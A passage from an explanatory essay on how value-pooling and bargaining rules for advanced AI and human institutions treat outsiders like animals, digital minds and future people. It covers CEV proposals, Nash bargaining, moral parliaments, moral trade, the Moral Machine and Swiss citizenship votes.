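- Their extrapolated wishes might be very strange. They might, for instance, want to become god-emperors who rule over other, suffering animals. A person can care about an animal's welfare without wanting to put its wishes in charge.
- Not everyone cares about animals. It is fairer to other people if those who do care spend some of their own influence on protecting them.

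Arbital concedes that the first two reasons would equally allow the people who build the AI to extrapolate only their own values. That leaves the third, which is partly about avoiding conflict, because other mammals are not sponsoring the project and won't get angry if it leaves them out. Yet the proposal includes infants and people who have never heard of AI, largely because ignoring powerless living people seems unkind, and it is hard to see why that reason should apply only to humans.

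Animals could still benefit from the arrangement. Arbital predicts that few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could give them almost anything else, so a small but determined minority should be able to prevent it. In the five-party example, four parties gave the outsiders no weight and the fifth gave them 0.2, and a reform that made each party worse off by 1 had a total value of −3. If technology reduces each party's loss to 0.1, the total rises to +1.5, even though no party gives the outsiders more weight than before. A majority would still vote against the reform, so the argument needs a rule that counts how strongly each party feels.

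It also requires that people who practise cruelty place little value on it. Arbital describes a hypothetical future in which 90% of people, even after reflection, would want to create artificial people and hurt them, and would enjoy this power so much that their preference outweighed the strong opposition of a minority. The 2004 paper treats a similar outcome as a real possibility.

### Including every sentient being

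Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues for extrapolating the wishes of all sentient beings, not only humans. Suppose an AI company proposed to extrapolate only its chief executive's wishes, or only men's. After enough reflection, the executive might come to care about everyone equally, but few people would want to rely on that. Moret thinks animals have even less reason to rely on humans, who tend to care most about those similar to themselves and already inflict immense suffering on farmed animals for the sake of taste. Sentient computer programs, if they ever exist, would be in particular danger because someone could copy them in vast numbers.

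Moret would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. Future beings would be included once they came into existence. The alternative of satisfying whoever will exist after the AI acts would reward the AI for creating huge numbers of minds that are easy to please. Under Moret's rule, those already included decide which new beings to create, knowing that the newcomers will then have a say. This protects better against continuing harms than against irreversible ones. A being created to suffer could object as soon as it existed, but people born in 2200 could not bring back a forest cleared in 2100.

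Predators might bring violent wishes into the pool. Moret replies that the pool would also include their victims' wishes, and that few desires are as strong as the desire to escape intense suffering. The number of small animals may be a bigger problem. In an online discussion, Moret accepted that the wishes of ants or dust mites might dominate if the AI used animals' existing wishes, but thought this much less clear if it used their extrapolated ones. This is not very reassuring, because nobody knows what an ant's extrapolated wishes would be.

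Moret argues that including all sentient beings would be much better if it worked, but does not claim that anyone should definitely try to build an AI that does this. An AI that valued digital minds might create a great many of them and fail to detect that they were suffering. People who want a human-only pool might also react so strongly that animals ended up worse off.

### Reflection, proxies and fixed protections

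The co-operative could try to protect the hens in three ways. One is reflection, in which the households learn how caged hens live and think it over before they vote. If one of the five indifferent households changes its mind, the hens win by five to four, and nobody has imposed anything on the members.

The main objection is that people may still disagree after reflection. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent, in which case the AI should shut down safely. If people disagree only on some matters, the AI would leave those matters alone under the proposal on Arbital, as it would with pizza toppings. But if people disagree about eating chicken, leaving the choice to each person does not protect the chickens. Yudkowsky suggested that preventing something should require less agreement than bringing it about, which would help if the AI treated cruelty as something to prevent.

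Agreement would not guarantee a good result either. Baum cites the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out.

The co-operative could instead appoint a proxy to vote for the hens. It would have to choose the proxy, decide how the proxy should find out what hens want, and settle how many votes to give them. One vote for the hens would make the result a five-all tie, and two would let them win six to five. If the farm has 300 hens and each gets a vote, the proxy would decide every vote. A veto would be less useful, because the hens are already in cages and a veto can only block change.

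The proxy may also be wrong about what the hens want. Baum points out that interpreting animals' behaviour or brain scans requires sweeping assumptions. Future people don't yet have any behaviour to observe. Unlike a person who lends a friend their vote, a hen can't complain if the proxy misuses it, and by the time future people can complain, it may be too late. Proxies may still be better than having no one speak for these groups, and some experiments, covered later with citizens' assemblies, have asked people to speak for future generations.

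Finally, the co-operative could fix some protections before anyone votes. Its founding rules might forbid eggs from caged hens and leave everything else to the members. Unlike reflection, such a ban would protect hens even if no member ever cared about them. A proxy could do that too, but only with enough votes to outvote the members.

But someone has to justify the rule without appealing to the members' values, and that person could be mistaken. Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into the proposal because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks programming an AI to promote glorious death in battle. This objection is serious, but it also applies to the choice of whose values to pool. Designers who start with humans alone are making that choice for everyone else, and they could be mistaken too.

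Some proposals combine fixed limits with pooling. Arbital suggests letting the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors accept or reject the overall result. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else's welfare given the power to do so. If they rejected the second result too, the AI would shut down. This could stop a cruel majority, but only if the contributors cared about the victims.

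Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, describes an AI that would mainly maximise total experienced well-being and follow society's values where this did not reduce the total by much. Hens' well-being would then count whatever people thought of them, but a large enough gain to others could still justify sacrificing them.

A narrow ban on severe suffering is probably the easiest fixed protection to defend, because it requires less knowledge of what hens want than a proxy would need, and people with very different values can accept it. Reflection and proxies could then deal with harder questions, such as how much space a hen should have.

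### Manipulating the pool

Each of these arrangements gives people a reason to try to change the combined values. Baum uses "manipulation" for any action that shifts society's combined values in the direction the person acting prefers. Designers can do this when they set the rules. There may be several defensible ways to decide who counts, and a designer can choose the one likely to give the result they want, then defend it on principle. For example, someone who wanted cheap eggs could argue that only people who buy eggs should have a say.

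After the designers have set the rules, other people can manipulate the pool by changing who is in it. In Baum's most extreme example, one country builds a powerful AI that follows the values of everyone alive, and a rival country kills the first country's entire population so that the AI will follow the values of the rival's people instead.

Past violence may already have had a similar effect. Baum notes that Indigenous peoples tend to place more intrinsic value on nonhumans and future generations than other populations. Without genocide, there would be many more Indigenous people today, and a poll of all humanity would probably show more concern for nonhumans and future generations.

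If AI systems had votes, someone could also add a billion voters by copying one system. Baum sees a dilemma, because giving every copy a vote could let them outvote everyone else, while denying AI systems the vote merely because they would win resembles apartheid. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy would avoid the problem by never building AI systems that deserve a vote. Proxies raise a similar problem, because whoever votes on behalf of billions of future people could outvote everyone alive.

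Not all manipulation in this broad sense is bad, since Baum's examples include teaching ethics and campaigning for women's suffrage. But the pooled values can't be the standard for telling good manipulation from bad, because manipulation changes them. An AI instructed only to follow the values of all living adults would not break that rule by murdering people who disagree, since the dead no longer count. The objection to murder has to come from elsewhere, such as existing law or a moral principle that does not depend on who is still alive.

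## Bargains and trades between value systems

People who give outsiders no weight may still agree to protect them in exchange for something else. A minority's concern for outsiders can therefore survive a negotiation, as long as the minority can offer something the others want.

Suppose Mira and Joel share a kitchen. At present they buy cheap chicken from a factory farm and split the washing-up. Mira cares greatly about how the chickens live. Joel mildly prefers cheap food, likes meat and hates washing up. Compared with the present arrangement, which is their default:

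- Buying chicken from a higher-welfare farm is worth 10 to Mira and costs Joel 2.
- Buying no meat at all is worth 18 to Mira and costs Joel 5.
- Having Mira do all the washing-up costs her 3 and is worth 6 to Joel.

| Plan | Mira's gain | Joel's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap chicken, shared washing-up (default) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher-welfare chicken, shared washing-up | 10 | −2 | 8 | Joel refuses |
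| No meat, shared washing-up | 18 | −5 | 13 | Joel refuses |
| Cheap chicken, Mira washes up | −3 | 6 | 3 | Mira refuses |
| Higher-welfare chicken, Mira washes up | 7 | 4 | 11 | 28 |
| No meat, Mira washes up | 15 | 1 | 16 | 15 |

If they negotiate about chicken alone, Joel has no reason to agree to any change. If they also negotiate about the washing-up, each can give way on the issue they care less about, and both end up better off. The chickens live better too, even though Joel still doesn't care about them.

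The last two plans are both better than the default for Mira and Joel, so they still have to choose between them. The standard answer in economics is the Nash bargaining solution, which is the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over the default, among those that leave nobody worse off. Here that is higher-welfare chicken, with a product of 28 compared with 15 for going without meat. A weighted sum that counts Mira and Joel equally is higher for going without meat, by 16 to 11, even though Joel would gain almost nothing.

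In this case, maximising the sum does more for animals than maximising the product. But suppose Mira felt everything a tenth as strongly, so all her numbers were divided by ten. The sum would then be highest for cheap chicken with Mira washing up (5.7, against 4.7 for higher-welfare chicken). The chickens would gain nothing, and Mira would be worse off than when she started. The product would still be highest for higher-welfare chicken, because dividing all of Mira's gains by ten divides every product by ten and keeps them in the same order.

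The Nash solution depends on how each party trades one issue off against another, not on how strongly each party feels overall. Mira's influence therefore doesn't shrink if she is mild or grow if she claims to feel everything ten times as strongly.

The default matters a great deal, though. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that a party with little to gain from an agreement bargains from a stronger position. If Mira and Joel already bought higher-welfare chicken and split the washing-up, Mira would have less to gain, and the only plan in the table that would improve things for both of them would be the one with no meat. The better the default is for the animals, the better the bargain is for them.

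### Which compromise people prefer

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people find the sum or the product more reasonable. They asked American adults to imagine that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups. Some proposals cut the cost of a medical visit, and others cut waiting or travel times or lengthened people's lives. Participants chose the "best compromise".

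In one scenario, one proposal would save the first group $1 and the other two groups $101 each, while another would save all three groups $51 each. The first proposal has the higher sum of savings ($203 against $153), but the second has a much higher product (132,651 against 10,201).

The two rules usually agree. When each group's benefit could only be 1, 51 or 101, they disagreed in 162 of 19,657 scenarios. The main test used 18 scenarios in which they disagreed and 11 in which they agreed, with 102 participants in each of four conditions. Participants saw the numbers alone or with a bar chart whose total area represented the sum, a 3D chart whose volumes represented the product, or both charts.

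When the rules disagreed, participants who saw only numbers chose the product rule's answer in 116 of 216 responses (54%) and the sum rule's in 37 (17%). Guessing would give 33% for each. With the bar chart, the shares were 76% and 12%, even though the chart should, if anything, have helped the sum rule. People also preferred the product rule's answer to the answers given by a rule that considers only the worst-off group and by sums that subtract a penalty for inequality.

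The result without charts is less convincing than it looks, because many people were probably struggling with the numbers. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of responses from people without charts picked it, compared with 73% from those with the bar chart. Moore and colleagues doubt that anyone was multiplying in their head, and they leave open how people reached their answers.

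Every group that the proposals affected also counted in the calculation. The experiment therefore shows that people dislike a compromise that leaves one of the parties with almost nothing, but not whether they would mind if that happened to a group outside the calculation, such as hens.

Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models, with written descriptions of the calculations in place of charts. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But when the rules agreed, it did no better than chance on the simpler scenarios unless the prompt described how to calculate the product. On scenarios with randomly chosen numbers, it did better than chance in every condition. Claude 3 performed similarly, and smaller models matched people less well. GPT-4 may therefore have reached the answer most people chose in a different way than they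 did, though all these models are now several generations old.

Choosing between the sum and the product would rarely change the answer in the existing datasets that Moore and colleagues checked. In one large collection of everyday moral dilemmas, the two rules disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, about 1.5%.

### A parliament of moral theories

Bargaining can also help one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) develop an idea that Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

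In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least.

| Moral theory | Delegates | Dishes it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40 | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates matters | 30 | Linguine |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10 | Curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Linguine or curry |

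If Kira followed the theory she finds most likely, she would eat the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would eat the linguine, which 50 delegates support. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly opposes it, while 60 strongly oppose the pie and ten strongly oppose the linguine. That choice would spare the clams, even though Kira gives only a 10% chance to the theory on which they matter.

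Whether a majority has reason to bargain with a minority depends on the voting rule. Under ordinary majority voting, a bloc with 51 of 100 delegates has no reason to offer the others anything. Newberry and Ord propose that each option's chance of winning should equal its share of the vote. Ten delegates would then have a 10% chance of getting their way, which gives the majority a reason to offer them something.

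A lottery could also select something that almost everyone opposes. To avoid this, the delegates would negotiate believing that a lottery would decide, but the option with the most votes would win. This works only with imaginary delegates, because real ones would soon notice that the lottery never takes place.

Newberry and Ord use informal judgment to conclude that the parliament would choose the curry, since they haven't specified its workings precisely enough to calculate an answer. They acknowledge that its choices can form a cycle, as majority votes can. Considering every decision of a lifetime together would solve this, but nobody could work out the result.

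Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the idea precise with a version of the Nash product that gives more influence to theories with higher credence. This method needs a default, the outcome if the theories fail to agree. That is a problem because theories don't really bargain, so there is no fact about what that outcome would be. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse overall than at least one version of the main alternative, which adds up how good each option is according to each theory, weighted by credence.

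### Moral trade

Unlike theories, real people have a default if they fail to agree. Moral trade is trade that is possible because people's moral views differ (Ord, 2015). In one of Ord's examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, while her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other values more. Victoria roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering without changing Paul's mind about animals.

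Trade can help outsiders even when the two sides are completely opposed on an issue. Ord imagines that Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. If the campaigns are equally effective, the donations cancel out. Both donors would rather the $2,000 went to Oxfam, and if they agree to send it there, people in poor countries benefit.

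Ord observes that there is strikingly little trade of this kind, and thinks the main obstacle is trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul is keeping to the diet, which she could check or secure with a deposit. She also needs to know that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which no contract can establish and Paul himself may not know.

Offers can also create bad incentives. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat, hoping a vegetarian will pay them to stop. Ord thinks this could cancel much of the benefit in some areas, but doubts it would make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers they strongly believed were backfiring.

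Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge planned to pair donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead. It closed before pairing any, probably because of unresolved legal questions. Vote-swapping websites operated in 2000 and 2004, so the idea isn't purely theoretical. But these cases show only that strangers will sometimes trade votes, which is much easier than monitoring someone's diet for years.

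### Paying together for what everyone values a little

Victoria's trade works because she cares a lot about animals. Many people care only slightly about a distant group, and not enough to help it on their own. Christiano (2020) argues in *Moral public goods* that such people may still all want everyone to contribute jointly.

His example is a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant and cares as much about themselves as about all the peasants combined. An extra dollar does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves. Giving away a dollar is therefore worth only one cent to the noble who gives it. But if all thousand nobles give a dollar, each of them gets $10 worth of what they care about for $1. All of them would therefore vote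 for a tax that makes every noble give, even though none of them will donate voluntarily.

The arithmetic is much the same as in the model of Californians who buy caged eggs but vote to ban them. Christiano lists animal welfare among the causes that governments might fund for this reason. He acknowledges that a tax would leave people who care about nobody else worse off, and he accepts this.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the argument to the far future. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The paper describes a million people who each control a galaxy. Each values spending on a private project a thousand times as much as the same spending on something they all value, such as a flourishing civilisation. If each acts alone, they all spend everything on private projects. If they all switch to the shared good,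 each gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, which makes them a thousand times better off by their own standards.

But each person would do even better if everyone else paid for the shared good. A contract that requires everyone to sign fails if one person refuses. If it needs only 90% to sign, people can refuse and hope that enough others will sign. Future technology might even let people alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that they had no reason to pay for it. Forethought doubts that voluntary agreements can solve this problem and, for now, favours governments that can tax.

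Forethought also acknowledges that the argument depends on how people spend their money. Someone who always gives 5% to good causes, however much good the money does, won't increase that share when others contribute too. Forethought thinks much present-day giving works like this, which weakens the case for expecting large gains.

Even when people cooperate successfully, they may help only a narrow group. If a nationalist values a benefit to their own nation 100 times as much as one to humanity, they would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide. Humans might likewise fund the happiness of minds like their own and neglect other minds. Joint funding works best for groups that almost everyone cares about a little. If only a few people care about fish, the welfare of fish will depend on those people having something to trade.

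### Where bargaining fails outsiders

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives a cautiously hopeful account of trade. It argues that even if most people care little about digital minds, a minority that does care could secure much better treatment for them, as long as the others have to give up little. It presents such trade as a more likely route to a very good future than nearly everyone sharing the same correct moral view. But trade can only work this well if power is spread widely, people can make and keep agreements, majorities don't ban what minorities value, and threats don't destroy the gains.

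None of these conditions gives the outsiders themselves a place in the bargain. The chickens in Mira and Joel's kitchen affect the Nash product only because Mira cares about them, and she has other interests. Suppose Joel could also give her the larger bedroom, which would add 25 to her gain and take 2 from his. If she gets the bedroom and washes up, and they buy cheap chicken, she gains 22 and he gains 4, for a product of 88. Switching to higher-welfare chicken would raise her gain to 32 but halve his to 2, and the product would fall to 64. The Nash bargain therefore gives Mira the bedroom and keeps the cheap chicken, though she cares about the chickens as much as before.

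If the chickens' gain were included in the product, leaving them at the default would make the product zero, so any plan that made all three parties better off would have a higher product. Nash bargaining gives this strong protection directly only to the parties to the bargain.

Threats can make negotiating worse than not negotiating. Suppose Joel says that, unless they reach a deal, he will buy so much factory-farmed chicken that Mira would rate the result at −40. Doing so would lower his own rating by only 1. If Mira believes him, this becomes the new default. The largest product now comes from cheap chicken with Mira washing up (37 × 7 = 259, against 47 × 5 = 235 for higher-welfare chicken). The threat works only because Mira cares so much about the chickens, yet they gain nothing and she ends up worse off than before the negotiation.

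Forethought gives a similar example, in which Alice threatens to mistreat animals to extract resources from Bob. People who care about others may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they have even if nobody carries out a threat. If people do carry them out, the suffering could outweigh everything that trade had achieved. Laws against threats would help, but Forethought isn't confident that everyone would accept such laws or that they would last. Forethought says it hasn't studied the problem in depth, and little public research exists, partly because writing about threats can make them more likely.

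Some people also refuse certain trades on moral grounds. Suppose Mira believes that buying any meat is wrong and won't agree to a plan that includes it. If Joel believes her, he might accept the meatless plan, since it still leaves him 1 ahead. But if he lost 7 instead of 5 by giving up meat, he would refuse, and they would go on buying cheap chicken. Ord argues that people with strict moral rules can still make many trades, since most trades don't require anyone to break a rule. Such people may even be better trading partners if their rules forbid lying and breaking promises.

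People with other views have little to trade because they compete for the same thing. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both value worship but follow different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with Bob, because no single act of worship can serve both gods. Forethought expects this problem to be worst among people who always want more resources for their own ideal.

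Unequal power can also shrink the gains. Suppose Mira and Joel can follow different plans on different days, with gains proportional to the number of days spent on each, and that Mira does all the washing-up. With equal power, the Nash solution is to eat no meat on just under a quarter of days and higher-welfare chicken on the rest. If Joel had almost all the bargaining power, they would buy higher-welfare chicken on just over 30% of days and cheap chicken on the others. At 30%, Mira would be no better off than under the default, so she would not accept less. But if Joel could order the food and assign the chores without her consent, she would have nothing to bargain with.

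## Surveys and referendums: adding up opinions without discussion

Surveys and most referendums count answers that people give separately, usually about one issue at a time. Someone who cares a great deal about chickens can't offer other people something in return for treating the birds better, as they could when bargaining. Whether the result favours outsiders depends mostly on how much people already care about them and on which answers the question allows.

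### How far people's concern extends

In *Moral expansiveness*, Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) asked Americans to place each of 30 people, animals and natural things in one of four zones. The inner circle (3 points) is for those whose welfare the participant feels personally obliged to ensure. The outer circle (2 points) is for moderate concern, and the fringes (1 point) are for minimal concern without any obligation. Anything outside the boundary scores 0. Total scores range from 0 to 90.

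The 117 people in the first study scored 44 on average, but the highest and lowest totals were 67 points apart. The 30 items fall into ten groups of three, so each group can score from 0 to 9. The standard deviation measures how far people's answers spread from the average.

| Group | Items | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | relative, partner, close friend | 8.90 | 0.40 |
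| Own group | fellow citizen, neighbour, co-worker | 6.40 | 1.58 |
| Admired people | president, soldier, charity worker | 5.39 | 1.68 |
| Stigmatised people | refugee, gay person, person with a mental disability | 5.35 | 2.00 |
| Other groups | foreigner, political opponent, person of another religion | 4.52 | 1.92 |
| More sentient animals | chimpanzee, dolphin, cow | 3.85 | 2.35 |
| Environment | coral reef, old-growth forest, Grand Canyon | 3.53 | 2.39 |
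| Less sentient animals | chicken, fish, bee | 2.64 | 2.30 |
| Plants | redwood, apple tree, rose bush | 2.52 | 2.20 |
| Villains | murderer, terrorist, child molester | 1.10 | 1.77 |

On average, participants scored chickens, fish and bees slightly below 3, the score a group gets when someone places all its members on the fringes. But people disagreed far more about animals than about family. If a panel of these participants protected only those whom every panel member placed in the inner circle, it would protect hardly anyone beyond relatives and close friends. Averaging their scores would give chickens some weight, though much less than a neighbour.

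Pooling can correct people's blind spots only if those blind spots differ, and the study also bears on whether they do. People who cared more about other human groups tended to care somewhat more about animals too (correlations of 0.36 for the more sentient animals and 0.26 for the less sentient ones, where 1 would be a perfect match). Concern for villains had almost no correlation with concern for animals. A large group is therefore likely to include some people who would speak up for bees and some, not necessarily the same ones, who would speak up for prisoners. This modestly supports the hopeful view of pooling, provided the rule lets a few people's concern count.

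People may claim more concern than they would act on. In a later study, Crimston and colleagues invited participants to join a letter-writing campaign for the Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals. Each extra point on the scale raised the odds of joining by about 6%, after allowing for empathy and several other traits, with a plausible range from almost nothing to 11%. The scale therefore seems to measure real concern, though only roughly.

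Moral concern also varies by society. *Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (2022), a study of 36 countries, found smaller moral circles where people trusted one another less, saw more economic inequality, or thought society was breaking down. These correlations suggest that the same voting rule could protect different beings in different countries, but they do not establish that restoring trust would widen anyone's concern.

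Opinion on AI systems is at least as divided as opinion on animals. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that moral concern for AI rose between 2021 and 2023 in a nationally representative survey of US adults. In 2023, about one in five respondents thought that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. A majority vote among respondents would have denied it those rights, but a 38% minority is large enough to affect a bargain or a weighted sum. The survey also found that 69% wanted to ban the development of sentient AI. People might support a ban to spare AI systems from suffering or to protect humans from them, so it is hard to tell whether this figure reflects moral concern for AI. People's sense of threat from AI had also risen.

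### The Moral Machine

The largest attempt to collect moral preferences for use in machines is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at MIT launched in June 2016. It shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and asks which of two groups the car should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

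Each group contains between one and five characters, drawn from a set of 20 that includes a baby, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The scenarios vary nine factors at once, including species, age, sex, social status, the number of characters and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more often people spared characters on one side of the contrast, such as the young, than on the other, such as the old, averaging over everything else in the scene. The gap between young and old was 49 percentage points, so people spared the young roughly three times in four.

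The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People also favoured those crossing legally and, less strongly, women, fit people and people of high status. When the researchers compared characters one at a time, dogs ranked slightly above criminals, and cats ranked last. On the measures used here, the ranking of dogs above criminals is an unusual case of a pet getting more protection than a human. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, told Scientific American for *Survey Polls the World* that putting dogs before criminals was unethical.

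Pooling did not hide a conflict between large demographic blocs. Almost 493,000 users gave their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and dividing them by any of these never produced two groups with opposite preferences on any factor. Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 of them into three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
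- The Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Its preferences for the young and for people of high status were weaker.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. It favoured the young and high-status people more strongly, but its preference for humans over pets was much weaker than elsewhere.

A pet's chances would therefore depend on which countries' users were included. People from countries with greater economic inequality also treated high- and low-status characters more unequally.

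The users chose to take part and were probably younger and keener on technology than the general public, so nobody should treat their answers as the considered view of humanity. In 2017 a small German government commission on automated driving agreed with the users that human life takes priority over animal life. But it also prohibited any choice between people based on personal features such as age, so it gave old people much stronger protection than the users did.

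### Turning the answers into a voting system

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, went further and built a system that could make such choices for a car. It used about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million Moral Machine users. It would act only if the car had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it. The method has four steps:

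1. Ask each voter to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Use the answers to estimate how much weight the voter gives to each feature of an outcome, such as the number of children or dogs it spares.
3. Average the weights of all the voters to get a single model.
4. When a dilemma arises, choose the outcome with the highest score in the averaged model.

The model describes an outcome with a list of numbers x, one for each feature, and a voter with a list of weights β. The voter's score for the outcome is β·x, the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds random noise to each score. The probability that the voter prefers x to y is then Φ(β·x − β·y), where Φ converts the difference in scores into a probability using the normal distribution. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 84%.

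Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, once there is a single model of this kind, nearly all the familiar voting rules pick the outcome with the highest score, so they conclude that designers need not worry about which rule to use. The important choice comes earlier, in the third step, because averaging the weights is a form of weighted sum and can overrule a majority.

Suppose the car can save one person or four dogs. Two voters give a person a weight of 1 and a dog 0.2, so the four dogs total 0.8 and both voters slightly favour the person. A third voter gives a dog the same weight as a person, and therefore strongly favours the dogs. Under a simple vote, the car saves the person by two to one. Under the averaged model, each dog has a weight of about 0.47. The four dogs then score about 1.87 against the person's 1, so the car saves the dogs.

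The researchers tested how much was lost by averaging. In dilemmas with two options, the averaged model agreed with a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time, falling to 95.1% with ten options. But that vote split each voter's ballot among the options according to the probability that they would prefer each one, rather than counting heads. In the invented example, the two voters who lean towards the person would each contribute only 0.58 of a vote to that side, and the dogs would win again with about 61% of the total. The test therefore does not show how often the system would overrule a majority of its voters.

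Each user made only about 14 comparisons, perhaps without much thought. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out, and they cite an earlier suggestion that pooling might also cancel out individuals' moral mistakes. But averaging would not remove a bias that most users share, such as one against homeless people.

*A Voting-Based System* also changed what the data were for. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that the data were originally collected to describe people's preferences, and that some of the same researchers then proposed using them to automate decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the change. Still, it isn't clear that people who clicked through 13 cartoon accidents agreed to have their answers help decide who dies in a real one.

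A later application of the method to food donations in Pittsburgh avoids some of these problems. The voters were a few dozen people involved in the scheme, and many of them made up to 100 comparisons each. They included representatives of organisations that receive the food, so some of those who depended on the decision were represented, unlike the dogs in the Moral Machine.

### Did the game create the rankings?

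A Moral Machine user can't say that the car should ignore sex or social status. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this restriction affected people's answers. They asked about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain how to program a self-driving car, and let about half of them choose equal treatment. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% chose to save women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it.

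Bigman and Gray ran a second study to test whether people had liked the extra option because, unlike the others, it did not mention killing. This time, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The exception was obedience to the law, where 53.1% preferred to spare the law-abiding.

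In their reply, Awad and colleagues point out that even this change of wording reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. They also report unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After finishing the game, 585,531 users adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning not at all. For sex, fitness and status, the midpoint was the most common answer. But most users favoured humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people crossing legally.

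Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's answers in the game, which could have kept people close to their earlier choices. But almost everyone moved at least one slider, and the preferences for the young and for humans also held among users who had moved the sliders for those factors.

The design probably created much of the apparent wish to sacrifice men or homeless people. The evidence about age is conflicting, since about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and old people treated equally. There is no such conflict about species. Bigman and Gray did not ask about animals, and most people chose not to value humans and pets equally when the sliders let them.

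Equal treatment also does not determine what a self-driving car should do if it will hit a woman unless it swerves into a man. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people mainly want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics should not influence the choice, and that designers must combine this with a further rule. The car could choose at random, alternate, or stay on course. Staying on course was the most popular option in their study, and it is impartial between men and women, but it does not protect whoever is already in the car's path.

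People may also want something different for themselves than they endorse for everyone. Three of the Moral Machine researchers had earlier found that people thought a car should value passengers and pedestrians equally, but would rather buy one that protected its passengers. Similarly, some Californians voted for cage-free eggs but bought caged ones. A survey about the rules for all cars will probably show more concern for pedestrians than sales figures would.

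### Swiss votes on who may become a citizen

Real votes affect people's lives, and Switzerland has provided an unusually good test. Immigrants who want to become Swiss apply to their local municipality, and for many years most municipalities let residents vote on each applicant. Some sent voters a leaflet about the candidates and then held a secret ballot, but most held a show of hands at a citizens' assembly. The applicants were outsiders asking to join the group that was voting, and had no vote themselves.

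In July 2003 the Swiss Federal Court ruled that secret ballots on citizenship were unconstitutional. Rejected applicants had a right to appeal, so rejections had to come with reasons, which secret ballots don't provide. A further ruling in 2004 put pressure on the assemblies too. About 600 municipalities then had to hand these decisions to their elected councils.

Hainmueller and Hangartner (2019), in *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?*, used this change to study about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009. They compared each municipality before and after the switch, and subtracted changes that affected all municipalities in a given year. Under direct voting, about 2% of eligible foreigners became citizens each year. Moving the decision to the council raised the rate by 1.22 percentage points, or about 60% (95% confidence interval 44% to 79%).

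The effect also grew over time. In a summary of the paper, Hainmueller and Hangartner put the increase at about 50% in the first year and more than 100% in later years. They estimate that without the switch, about 12,000 fewer immigrants would have become citizens over five years.

Several checks support the claim that the switch caused the rise:

- Municipalities did not choose when to switch, and their naturalisation rates showed no unusual trend in the five years beforehand.
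- Applications took three to five years to reach a vote, so a sudden improvement in the applicants could not explain the jump.
- A federal office decides on applications from people married to Swiss citizens. Their naturalisation rate did not change when the municipality switched.

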